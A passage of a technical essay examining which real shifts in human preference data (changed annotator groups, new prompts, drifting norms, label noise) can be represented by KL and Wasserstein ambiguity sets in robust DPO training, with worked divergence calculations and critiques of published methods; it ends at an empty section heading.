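# Which real preference shifts can KL and Wasserstein balls around preference data represent?

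## What can change between training preferences and deployment preferences?

In preference optimization, annotators read a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer, and developers then train a language model to be more likely to write the kind of response they chose. The people who later use the model are mostly different people, who write different prompts months or years afterwards. Distributionally robust optimization is a general method for dealing with such mismatches. It minimizes the worst average loss over a set of distributions near the training data, rather than the average loss on the training data alone. That set is usually a ball, meaning every distribution within a fixed distance of the data, where distance is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence or the Wasserstein distance. Whether robust training helps depends in large part on whether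 the ball contains the distribution that occurs in deployment.

### Preference records and the DPO loss

A preference record consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the annotator preferred. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 40,476 such comparisons. The prompts come from two public collections of chatbot conversations, one ending in April 2023 and the other in April 2024. Seventeen language models that were popular in August 2024 wrote the responses. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions judged them, with three to five people on each pair. Even a large and careful dataset is therefore tied to a specific set of prompts, models and annotators, and to the time when it was collected.

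For a given prompt and pair, annotators rarely all agree, so what the data hold is a probability that one response beats the other. Developers usually model that probability with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns every response a hidden score $r$ and makes the choice depend on the difference in scores:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

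Here $x$ is the prompt and $a$ and $b$ are the responses. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains the usual interpretation, in which this probability is the chance that an annotator drawn at random from the population picks $a$.

But a mixed population may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half the annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ nine times in ten, while the other half have no preference. The pooled share is 0.70 for both comparisons, so a single set of Bradley-Terry scores would predict about 0.84 for $a$ over $c$. If each half separately follows the model, the true pooled share is only 0.74. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give exact conditions for when the model fits. They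 also prove that when it doesn't, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The learned scores can therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collected, as well as on what people prefer.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the training method, DPO, on which most of the robust variants build. The older approach first fits a reward model (a network that outputs the score $r$) and then tunes the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That tuning problem has a known solution: the best model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi(a \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt,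 and this extra term cancels when one subtracts the score of one response from that of another. DPO can therefore skip the reward model. It computes a margin directly from the language model $\pi_\theta$ in training (the policy, in the field's vocabulary):

$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)},$$

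where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other one. The margin is the log-odds with which the policy implicitly ranks the preferred response above the other, and the loss on a record is $-\log\sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$, the same loss as in logistic regression. It equals 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2, so confident rankings in the wrong direction are expensive. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers one response of a pair, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the margin in its favor is $\log(p/(1-p))$.

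DPO is still in regular use. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main methods in current post-training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) applied DPO twice to an open 70-billion-parameter model, first with a fixed dataset and then with newly generated responses.

### The robust objective

DPO training treats the dataset as a stand-in for the population distribution, the unknown distribution from which the records came. The dataset itself is the empirical distribution $\hat P$, which puts equal probability on each record and none elsewhere. Robust DPO replaces the average over $\hat P$ with a maximum over a set of distributions $Q$:

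$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \,:\, D(Q,\hat P) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big].$$

The ambiguity set is the set of distributions over which the maximum is taken. When $D$ is a distance or divergence, this set is a ball of radius $\rho$ centred at $\hat P$. The inner maximization, which the literature calls the adversary, finds the distribution in the set with the highest expected loss for the current policy. The outer minimization then improves the policy against that distribution. A radius of zero gives ordinary DPO, at least for the KL and Wasserstein balls, and a larger radius protects against more distributions but somewhat lowers average performance.

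Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the choice of ambiguity set, as well as its radius, determines which shifts the training protects against. A KL ball limits how far the adversary can reweight records, and a Wasserstein ball limits how much probability it can move from some records to others, weighted by the distance moved. Neither limit is defined in terms of annotators, cultures or dates.

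In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) proposed two versions of direct preference optimization, one using a Wasserstein ball (WDPO) and one using a KL ball (KLDPO). Both are intended to protect against preferences that vary with geographical region, demographics, linguistic patterns and cultural trends. Each ball is drawn around a single pooled dataset, with no information about which group an annotator belongs to.

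### Splitting the distribution of a record

To see which real changes could correspond to which distributions, it helps to split the probability of a record into parts. Write $x$ for the prompt, $v$ for the pair of responses and $s$ for the label. Then

$$P(x, v, s) = P(x)\; P(v \mid x)\; P(s \mid x, v).$$

The prompt factor $P(x)$ depends on what users ask, the response factor $P(v \mid x)$ on which models write the candidates, and the label factor $P(s \mid x, v)$ on who judges and how. Xu and colleagues define their training distribution as the product of these factors, with responses drawn independently from one model and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their balls surround the whole product rather than each factor separately.

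The label factor hides a further structure, because it is an average over the people who might have labeled the record:

$$P(s \mid x, v) = \sum_g w_g(x,v)\; P_g(s \mid x, v).$$

Here $P_g$ gives the choices of group $g$, and $w_g$ is that group's share of the annotators who see this prompt and pair. The shares are the same for every prompt and pair if the developer assigns records to annotators at random, but they vary with the prompt if people write their own. This is presumably one reason why *MiCRo* (2025), a method for personalized preference learning, lets the weights depend on the prompt.

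*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the training data. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, perhaps 80% of whom have high incomes. Most customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less, and the students who need the grant lose out. The records contain no income field, so the developer sees only the pooled share of labels against the grant.

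### A running example

To compare different ambiguity sets on the same shift, suppose 90% of the training annotators belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority group, while the deployed model's users are split evenly between the two. The prompts and response pairs stay the same. On 30% of pairs, which we call contested, majority members choose response A with probability 0.9 and minority members with probability 0.1. On the other 70%, everyone chooses A with probability 0.95.

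On contested pairs, the share choosing A is therefore $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ in training and $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.50$ in deployment. Multiplying by how often each type of pair occurs gives the probabilities of the four types of record:

| Type of record | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Contested pair, A preferred | 0.246 | 0.150 |
| Contested pair, B preferred | 0.054 | 0.150 |
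| Other pair, A preferred | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Other pair, B preferred | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Ordinary DPO with a policy flexible enough to fit every pair would learn a margin of about 1.5 in favor of A on contested pairs. The average loss on those pairs is 0.47 under the training distribution and 0.96 under the deployment one. A policy with no preference between A and B would have a loss of 0.69 on them in deployment, so the confidence in A that DPO learned from the training pool increases the deployment loss. Over all pairs, the average loss rises from 0.28 in training to 0.43 in deployment.

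### Where the real mismatches fall

In the running example, only the group weights $w_g$ change. No individual changes their mind, but the probability of choosing A for the same prompt and pair drops, so this is a conditional preference shift at the level of records. Deployment can also add a group that was absent from training. This adds a term to the sum, and reweighting the old groups may not reproduce its effect. This could easily happen with the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), whose 3,603 annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and were told to rank responses purely by their own preferences, values and interests. Users in a sixth country may or may not resemble some mixture of these annotators.

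Data cleaning can also change the weights. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations on each pair that agreed most with one another, and dropped the pair if even these were far apart. This rule is a sensible way to remove careless answers, and it also raises measured agreement. But it can discard a minority's label or an entire contested pair, which would make the dataset look more unanimous than the annotators were.

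New prompts change the prompt factor. A shift in prompts alone leaves everyone's preferences on each prompt unchanged, but it can change the overall label statistics. In the running example, if prompts that lead to contested pairs became twice as common, the overall share of labels for A would fall from 0.91 to 0.87. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) presents its robust DPO as protection against this kind of shift. New responses, such as those from a newer model, would change the response factor instead.

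Papers disagree about which factors need protection. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that developers understand and control the process that produces prompts and responses, while labels remain noisy however many they collect, so it makes only the label factor robust. That seems right about how developers build a dataset, but the argument is much weaker for deployment, where users decide what to ask. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) lets group proportions, prompts and labels vary, each with its own radius, and holds only the response factor fixed, on the grounds that an existing dataset already fixes the pairs. It also gives each group its own prompt distribution, which is more realistic than the running example, since a change in who uses a model will usually also change what people ask it.

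When norms drift, the label factor depends on time, so $P(s \mid x, v)$ becomes $P_t(s \mid x, v)$. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) models this by time-stamping each record and letting a response's score depend on the date, with a limit on the total change. Drift and a changed population can look identical in the records. If the group sizes in the example stayed at 90% and 10%, but majority members chose A on contested pairs with probability 0.54 instead of 0.90, the pooled share would again be 0.50. Any ambiguity set defined on records alone therefore contains either both shifts or neither.

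Label noise differs from the other mismatches because it can occur even if nothing changes between training and deployment. The error is in the training labels, so the centre of the ball is in the wrong place. If annotators on the uncontested pairs accidentally marked the wrong response 10% of the time, A's share in the dataset would be 0.86 instead of the true 0.95. We can't detect this from one label per pair, because a share of 0.82 could come from two groups that disagree or from a single group that unanimously favors A but marks the wrong response 18% of the time.

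People sometimes change their answer when they judge the same pair of responses again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If every answer were an independent draw, 68% agreement would correspond to each person giving their usual answer about 80% of the time. Ten people are too few to establish a general rate, and some of the reversals may reflect real indifference between the two responses rather than mistakes. That distinction matters for robust training because indifference will persist in deployment, while a mistake moves the centre of the ball away from the preferences the developer wanted to measure.

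## Which distributions does a KL ball around a dataset contain?

The KL divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities they give to each record. For a shifted distribution $Q$ and a centre $P$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_z Q(z) \ln \frac{Q(z)}{P(z)},$$

where $z$ runs over all possible records. The natural logarithm makes the unit a nat. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and a KL ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$ allows values up to $\rho$.

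Swapping $Q$ and $P$ changes the KL divergence. KLDPO, the KL-based method of Xu and colleagues, puts the shifted distribution $Q$ first, as above. In this order, the divergence is infinite if any record has positive probability under $Q$ and none under $P$, so no ball of finite radius contains such a $Q$. Records that $Q$ drops add nothing to the sum, so dropping them doesn't make the divergence infinite. A review article, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), says that KL can "suppress" scenarios but cannot "pop" new ones. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in a later review with the same title, trace this property to how fast the penalty on the probability ratio grows. If the penalty grows only linearly, as in total variation, the ball does contain some distributions with new records.

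### Reweighting existing records

The support of the empirical distribution is the set of records in the dataset. Every distribution in a KL ball around the dataset therefore only reweights those records, and a larger radius only allows more uneven weights. No distribution in the ball includes a prompt that nobody submitted during data collection, or a response that none of the original models wrote.

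Each record also includes its label. If one annotator compared a pair and chose A, the dataset doesn't contain a record of the same pair with the label B. A distribution in the ball can give the existing record more weight, less weight or none, but it can't put any weight on a preference for B on that pair. If several annotators disagreed and the developer kept their labels separate, both versions are in the support, and distributions in the ball can change the split between them. They can't do this if the developer merged the labels into a single majority verdict.

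So when every pair has a single label, the ball contains no conditional preference shift in the strict sense, but it does contain rough substitutes. Suppose two similar prompts ask for advice on the same moral question, and the annotators chose the cautious answer for one and the blunt answer for the other. If the policy treats the two prompts alike, moving weight from the first record to the second has much the same effect as a shift in preferences toward blunt answers. If the policy is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, the reweighting doesn't change the best solution, because the best margin on each pair still favors its recorded label.

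### A ball around the population distribution

The theory of KLDPO instead centres the ball on the population distribution, with labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Finite scores give both labels positive probability under this model. Even when two responses differ in score by 5, the less popular one wins 0.7% of the time. Any change in labels therefore has a finite KL divergence from the population. If everyone came to prefer the less popular response in that pair, the divergence would be about 5 nats multiplied by the pair's share of all records.

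New responses are also possible in principle, because a language model that samples without cutting off unlikely words gives every text positive probability. That probability is usually minute, so a distribution concentrated on one specific new response would be very far from the centre. For prompts, the support depends on what the training population might have asked.

But the population behind a real dataset may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. For the models they tested on a public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt, scored them with an existing reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The lower-scoring response never wins, except perhaps in a tie. Reversed labels therefore have zero probability in both the population and the dataset, so a KL ball around either contains no distribution with reversed labels.

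### What a given radius allows

A simple rule shows how large a shift fits within a radius. Let $A$ be a set of records that makes up a share $a$ of the centre, and let $Q$ put all its weight on $A$. Inside $A$, the centre's probabilities are $a$ times the conditional probabilities $P(z \mid A)$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \ln\frac{1}{a} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid A)\big).$$

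The last term is zero if $Q$ keeps the relative weights within $A$ and positive otherwise. Putting all the weight on a share $a$ of the records therefore gives a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/a)$, and multiplying the weights of those records by the same factor gives exactly this minimum. For 10% of the records, the minimum is 2.30 nats.

Smaller changes follow the same pattern. Raising a set's share from $a$ to $b$ costs at least $b\ln(b/a) + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}$, which gives the following figures in nats:

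| Share of the records at the centre | Doubling the share | Raising it to one half | Raising it to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.19 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.004 | 1.61 | 4.61 |

Reweighting a dataset of $n$ equally weighted records gives a KL divergence from the original of at most $\ln n$, reached when one record has all the weight. For the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, this maximum is 10.6 nats, so a ball with a larger radius contains every possible reweighting.

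Dropping a small share of the records produces a much smaller KL divergence than concentrating on that share. The divergence from removing any 10% of the records is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.11 nats. It doesn't depend on what the records are about, so a radius that allows extra weight on one tenth of the dataset allows the same extra weight on any other tenth, whether it consists of minority labels, prompts about poetry or typing errors.

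### The running example in nats

In the running example, the minority's share rises from 10% among the annotators to 50% among the users. The divergence between the two sets of group weights is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.51.$$

The preference records change by much less. On contested pairs, the share choosing A falls from 0.82 to 0.50, a KL divergence of 0.263 nats. These pairs make up 30% of the data and the other 70% do not change, so the divergence between the two distributions of records is $0.3 \times 0.263 = 0.079$ nats.

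The two numbers differ because the records don't show which group an annotator belongs to. If they did, the divergence would be 0.51 nats, because the group weights change while each group's choices stay the same. Deleting the group field can't increase the divergence, because applying the same operation to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them (the data processing inequality). Most of the loss here comes from uncontested pairs. Both groups label these the same way, so the labels give no information about group membership, and $0.7 \times 0.51 = 0.36$ nats are lost. Contested pairs account for the remaining 0.07 nats of loss, since their labels only partly identify the group.

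*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the same inequality to keep a model's error bars valid when the data change. It reduces each record to a single score, and if the distribution of records shifts by no more than the radius, so does the distribution of scores. A developer who knows only how group shares in preference data might change can therefore use the divergence between the old and new group weights as a safe radius, at least for a ball around the population.

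The safe radius can be much too large, though. By the $\ln(1/a)$ rule, a ball of radius 0.51 contains every distribution obtained by deleting 40% of the records, whereas a radius of 0.079 lets the adversary delete only about 8%. Training over the larger ball therefore guards against many extreme shifts unrelated to the change in annotators.

### The worst distribution in the ball

Let $\ell_i$ be the current policy's loss on record $i$, $p_i$ the record's weight at the centre and $q_i$ its new weight. The adversary maximizes the average loss $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$ subject to two constraints: the divergence must not exceed $\rho$, and the weights must sum to one. Attaching a multiplier $\tau$ to the first constraint and $\mu$ to the second, and setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero, gives

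$$\ell_i - \tau\Big(\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} + 1\Big) - \mu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

The weights grow exponentially with the loss, and the multiplier $\tau$ acts as a temperature. If two records start with equal weights and their losses differ by $\tau$, the one with the higher loss gets about 2.7 times the other's weight. A high temperature leaves the weights almost unchanged, while a low one concentrates them on the records with the highest losses, whatever caused those losses.

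Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2026) point out in *RAD-TFM* that the radius, the losses and the centre together determine the temperature. They train tabular models on synthetic datasets, and their ball is centred on a distribution over the data generator's settings. Putting more weight on a setting therefore produces new datasets of that kind, whereas putting more weight on a record in a fixed preference dataset only repeats that record.

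If the records with the highest loss make up a share $\kappa$ of the centre and the radius is at least $\ln(1/\kappa)$, the adversary can move all the weight onto them and the temperature drops to zero. Xu and colleagues set this limiting case aside because $\kappa$ is usually close to zero. That is reasonable for the population, but $\kappa$ is at least $1/n$ in a dataset of $n$ records and can be substantial in a small batch.

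Substituting the weights back into the problem gives the worst-case loss as a minimum over a single number:

$$\max_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\tau > 0}\Big\{\tau\rho + \tau \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side depends on the centre only through an average, which a sample can estimate.

### Guarantees when the ball excludes the population

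This is why a ball around the dataset can still be useful when it excludes the distributions of interest. Suppose nearly every deployment prompt in the running example is new. The ball then excludes the deployment distribution, but it contains a reweighted version of the dataset that can serve as a substitute. Multiplying the weight of contested records labeled A by 0.61, and of those labeled B by 2.78, reproduces the deployment shares with a KL divergence of about 0.079 nats. If a policy was fixed in advance, its average loss on the reweighted dataset is a good estimate of its deployment loss. The uneven weights lower the estimate's precision only slightly, to that of an equally weighted sample 83% as large.

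Xu and colleagues bound the difference between the worst-case losses over the two balls. With probability $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$\bar\lambda\sqrt{\frac{e^{L/\underline\lambda}\,\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $L$ is the largest possible loss, and $\underline\lambda$ and $\bar\lambda$ are lower and upper limits on the temperature. The bound shrinks as the dataset grows, but the exponential factor can be enormous. For a largest loss of 1, it is about 22,000 at a temperature of 0.1 and about $10^{43}$ at 0.01, where no realistic dataset could make the bound informative.

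The bound also applies only to a policy chosen without looking at the data, but the proof uses it for the policy trained on those data. Xu and colleagues assume a simple class of policies with bounded parameters. A standard argument that proves the bound for every policy in that class at once would presumably fill the gap, with an extra factor for the number of parameters. The gap would be harder to fill for a large neural network.

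Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studied how to bound an expected loss using a ball around the empirical distribution. The conventional ball is large enough to contain the true distribution with 95% probability. Lam tested this on the loss of a shopkeeper who must order stock before knowing the demand, with 30 observations and 1,000 repetitions. The bounds contained the true expected loss at least 99.6% of the time, so the ball was larger than necessary for 95% coverage of the loss.

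Lam then used a radius of $1.92/n$, which is large enough for the one quantity of interest but too small for the whole distribution. Coverage was between 94% and 95.5%, close to the target. It was also above 94% with 50 or 80 observations of a continuous demand, even though the ball could not contain the true distribution. The empirical distribution puts all its probability on the observed points, and a continuous distribution gives any finite set of points zero probability. Preference records are discrete, but the situation is much the same because there are so many possible texts that nearly all future records will be new.

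Lam's result concerns sampling error when the population stays the same, so it doesn't guarantee anything about changed preferences. Its radius shrinks as the data grow, but a real shift doesn't shrink when the developer collects more data from the old population. With 40,476 records, the radius would be about 0.00005 nats, less than 1/1,600 of the divergence in the running example. (Lam uses the KL divergence in the opposite order, but the two orders nearly agree for small radii.)

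A more flexible model can break the guarantee even when the population is unchanged. In *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) considered data drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For any radius $r$, they constructed a continuous loss with one adjustable parameter such that, with probability one, some parameter value has a true expected loss above its worst-case loss over the KL ball. They also found a loss for which this happens at the parameter value that robust optimization selects, for every radius below $\ln 2$. The parameter can make the loss low on every observed point while the true average stays high, so no reweighting of the observed points gives a high loss. Similarly, a network that has memorized its training labels can have a low loss on every training point and a high true average loss.

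Their ball is more permissive than KLDPO's because it takes the KL arguments in the opposite order. A distribution in their ball of radius $r$ around the data can place up to $1-e^{-r}$ of its probability on points outside the dataset, or about 10% for a radius of 0.1, while a distribution in KLDPO's ball can place none there.

Liu and colleagues propose moving the data's probability a short distance before applying the KL limit. They measure that distance with a Wasserstein or Lévy-Prokhorov metric, both of which treat nearby points as similar. This restores the guarantee for every parameter value under mild conditions on the loss. But with the Lévy-Prokhorov metric, their bound for a finite sample grows exponentially with the number of small balls needed to cover the space of possible records. That number is manageable for a few numerical variables but far too large for text, so the result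 is more useful as evidence that KL balls need some notion of similarity than as a practical guarantee for language models.

### The radius implied by KLDPO's temperature

In KLDPO, Xu and colleagues fix the temperature $\tau$ instead of a radius and use the exponential weights directly. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) proves that such weights are optimal for an adversary that maximizes the expected loss minus a multiple of the KL divergence, with no hard limit on the divergence. At each step, the weights are still the worst case for a KL ball of some radius, which depends on how much the losses vary.

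If the losses are roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, the radius has a simple formula. Multiplying a normal density by $e^{\ell/\tau}$ shifts its mean by $s^2/\tau$ and leaves its spread unchanged. The divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is the squared shift divided by $2s^2$, so

$$\rho \approx \frac{s^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

Halving the temperature or doubling the spread of the losses therefore quadruples the radius. The formula fails when the weights concentrate on a few records, because the divergence can't exceed the log of the number of records weighted together.

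Xu and colleagues report temperatures of 0.1 and 0.05 for their 1B-parameter Llama model, 0.005 for the 3B model, and 0.01 and 0.005 for the 8B model. The value of $s$ has to be assumed. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero, every loss is 0.69 and $s$ is zero. Near that point, the standard deviation of the losses is about half that of the margins. The experiments used a DPO strength $\beta$ of 0.01, so if the difference between the two log-probability ratios in the margin varied across records with a standard deviation of 20 nats, $s$ would be 0.1. That seems plausible for responses of up to 1,024 tokens, but $s$ could easily be several times lower.

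The batch size in these runs was 128, which limits the divergence to $\ln 128 = 4.85$ nats. The implied radii, in nats, are:

| Temperature $\tau$ | $s = 0.01$ | $s = 0.03$ | $s = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | about 4.5 | near the limit |
| 0.005 | 2 | near the limit | near the limit |

The radius could thus grow from zero at the start of a run to several nats later, with no change in the settings. The weighting can become extreme at the lower temperatures. With $s = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.01$, a record one standard deviation above the average loss gets 22,000 times the weight of an average record, so one or two records would determine the update for the whole batch.

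The running example needs a radius of only 0.079. The losses of the policy that ordinary DPO learns there have a standard deviation of 0.64, so this radius corresponds to a temperature of about 2.2, over 20 times the highest value reported for the Llama runs. With $\tau = 0.1$, nearly all the weight would fall on the 3.5% of records with the highest loss, at a divergence of 3.35 nats. The exact calculation matters here because these losses are far from normal. The comparison with the Llama runs is loose, since a $\beta$ of 0.01 keeps the losses closer together unless the policy moves very far from the reference model. Still, nothing links the published temperatures to the size of a measured shift in preferences.

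How each batch is computed also affects the radius. Large training runs split each batch across several processors, and Xu and colleagues average the losses across all of them before computing the weights. The effective batch size was 128 for the Llama models and 64 for a smaller experiment on emotional text. The smaller experiment processed each batch on one processor in two successive steps, so unless the losses were also combined across steps, only 32 records shared a set of weights and the limit was 3.47 nats.

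The KLDPO appendix doesn't make clear whether the weights are normalized to sum to one across the batch. KLDPO subtracts the average loss from each record's loss before taking the exponential, and according to the appendix, the collection step is meant to reduce noise in that average. If the weights are normalized, the average cancels out and its noise has no effect. If they aren't, they don't form a probability distribution. Their mean would be about $e^{s^2/2\tau^2}$ for normal losses, so a low temperature would also greatly increase the size of the loss. The algorithm defines the weights only up to proportionality, which suggests that they are normalized but doesn't confirm it.

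Many robust methods compromise by computing weights within each batch. Michel and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that finding the exact temperature and normalization would require the loss on the entire dataset at every step, which takes too much computation for a large network. In the batch version, the adversary can move weight between records in the same batch but not from one batch to another. Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved for a broad family of ambiguity sets that this procedure minimizes a substitute objective that approaches the true one as the batch grows. For the KL penalty, the substitute is too low on average, because the logarithm of a batch average is on average below the logarithm of the full average.

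How large a batch must be seems to depend on the problem. In a linear regression experiment, *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) found that batch weights worked about as well as a corrected method with 1,000 records per batch, but had trouble with small batches. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel and colleagues, 2022) tested a related method that learns the weights with a second model. On a text classification task with a built-in bias, its accuracy on the worst-off group was 37.5% with batches of 4 and 42.3% with batches of 32, compared with 33.0% for ordinary training. Very small batches often contain no records of a rare type, so the weight those records should have received goes to the others. In batches of 128, this is a minor problem for a group that makes up 5% of the data, but a serious one for a group that makes up 0.5%,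 which would be absent from about half of the batches.

A developer who wants a constant radius can solve for the temperature instead of fixing it. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) does this for a KL ball over spans of text by minimizing the one-dimensional formula for the worst-case loss at each training step. If the losses are roughly normal and their spread doubles, the temperature doubles too, and the radius stays fixed. This adds little computation. It would also let a developer choose the radius from an estimate of the expected shift, such as the 0.51 nats between the group weights in the running example.

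## Which distributions does a Wasserstein ball contain?

The Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between records. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. A ground cost $c(z,z')$ sets the price of turning record $z$ into record $z'$. A transport plan $\gamma$ lists how much probability moves from each record to each other record, and the distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

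$$W(Q,P) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{z,z'} c(z,z')\,\gamma(z,z'),$$

where the plan must start from $P$ and end at $Q$.

Two distributions can have a finite Wasserstein distance without having any records in common. If the nearest prompt in the dataset is 0.2 away from a new prompt, moving 5% of the probability to the new one gives a distance of 0.01, while the KL divergence is infinite. A radius of 0.1 allows the adversary to move every record by 0.1, a tenth of the records by 1, or a hundredth of them by 10. The ball therefore contains distributions with very distant records, but those records can have only a small share of the probability.

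A ball around the dataset must also be large enough to cover the differences between the training records and future ones. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) gives a radius at which the ball contains the population distribution with a chosen probability. For large samples, this radius shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training records and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, doubling the dataset reduces the radius by only 0.07%.

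A much smaller radius can be enough to bound the loss, as Lam found for KL balls. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that with a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the worst-case loss is, up to a small remainder, an upper bound on the true loss for all parameter values at once. Like Lam's result, the guarantee covers sampling error from an unchanged population.

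### Prices for prompts, responses and labels

A simple ground cost for preference records adds up three prices, for changing the prompt $x$, the response pair $v$ and the label $s$:

$$c(z,z') = d_{\text{prompt}}(x,x') + d_{\text{response}}(v,v') + k\,\mathbf{1}[s \ne s'].$$

The last term adds $k$ when the preference is reversed. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues used the same construction for ordinary classification, with one distance for the input and a weight $\kappa$ for the label. They interpret $\kappa$ as the developer's trust in the labels. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) instead multiplies $\kappa$ by the difference between labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, so a reversal adds $2\kappa$ rather than $\kappa$.

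The label price matters only relative to the other two. Suppose we scale the prompt distance so that two unrelated prompts are 1 apart. A radius of 0.1 then lets the adversary move 10% of the records to unrelated prompts. Depending on the label price, it could instead spend the same budget on these reversals:

| Label price $k$ | Largest share of labels reversed at radius 0.1 | Radius needed for the running example |
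|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.0096 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.96 |
| Infinite | None | None is large enough |

If reversing a label adds little to the Wasserstein distance, a ball that allows even a modest change in prompts also allows everyone's preferences to reverse. If it adds a lot, a ball large enough for a realistic change in preferences also contains distributions in which nearly every prompt is on a different topic. A developer who expects a large change in preferences and only a small change in prompts must decide how many reversed labels should count as much as one prompt on a new topic.

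If the distance between different labels is infinite, every record keeps its label wherever it moves. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe this as a belief that the labels are exact, which they consider untenable in most applications. The overall share of each label can't change, but the share of labels for A on a specific pair can, because the adversary can move a record labeled B there from a similar pair.

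The way a dataset stores preferences can lower the transport cost of reversing them. Many DPO datasets list the preferred response first and have no separate label, so reversing a preference means swapping the two responses. If the ground cost treats the swap as two text changes, it costs twice the distance between the responses, even when changing a label has infinite cost. Reversing a preference between near-identical responses would then have a very low cost, which may be reasonable, since people often have no strong preference between them. Jian and Yang prevent such swaps by assigning infinite cost to any change in the responses, and use a separate set for labels.

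Xu and colleagues include the label in the record when they define the WDPO ball, so in theory the ball can contain reversed preferences. But they define the ball for a general metric and don't specify the distance between a record and the same record with its label reversed. Without that distance, the radius doesn't determine how large a preference shift the ball contains.

### The running example

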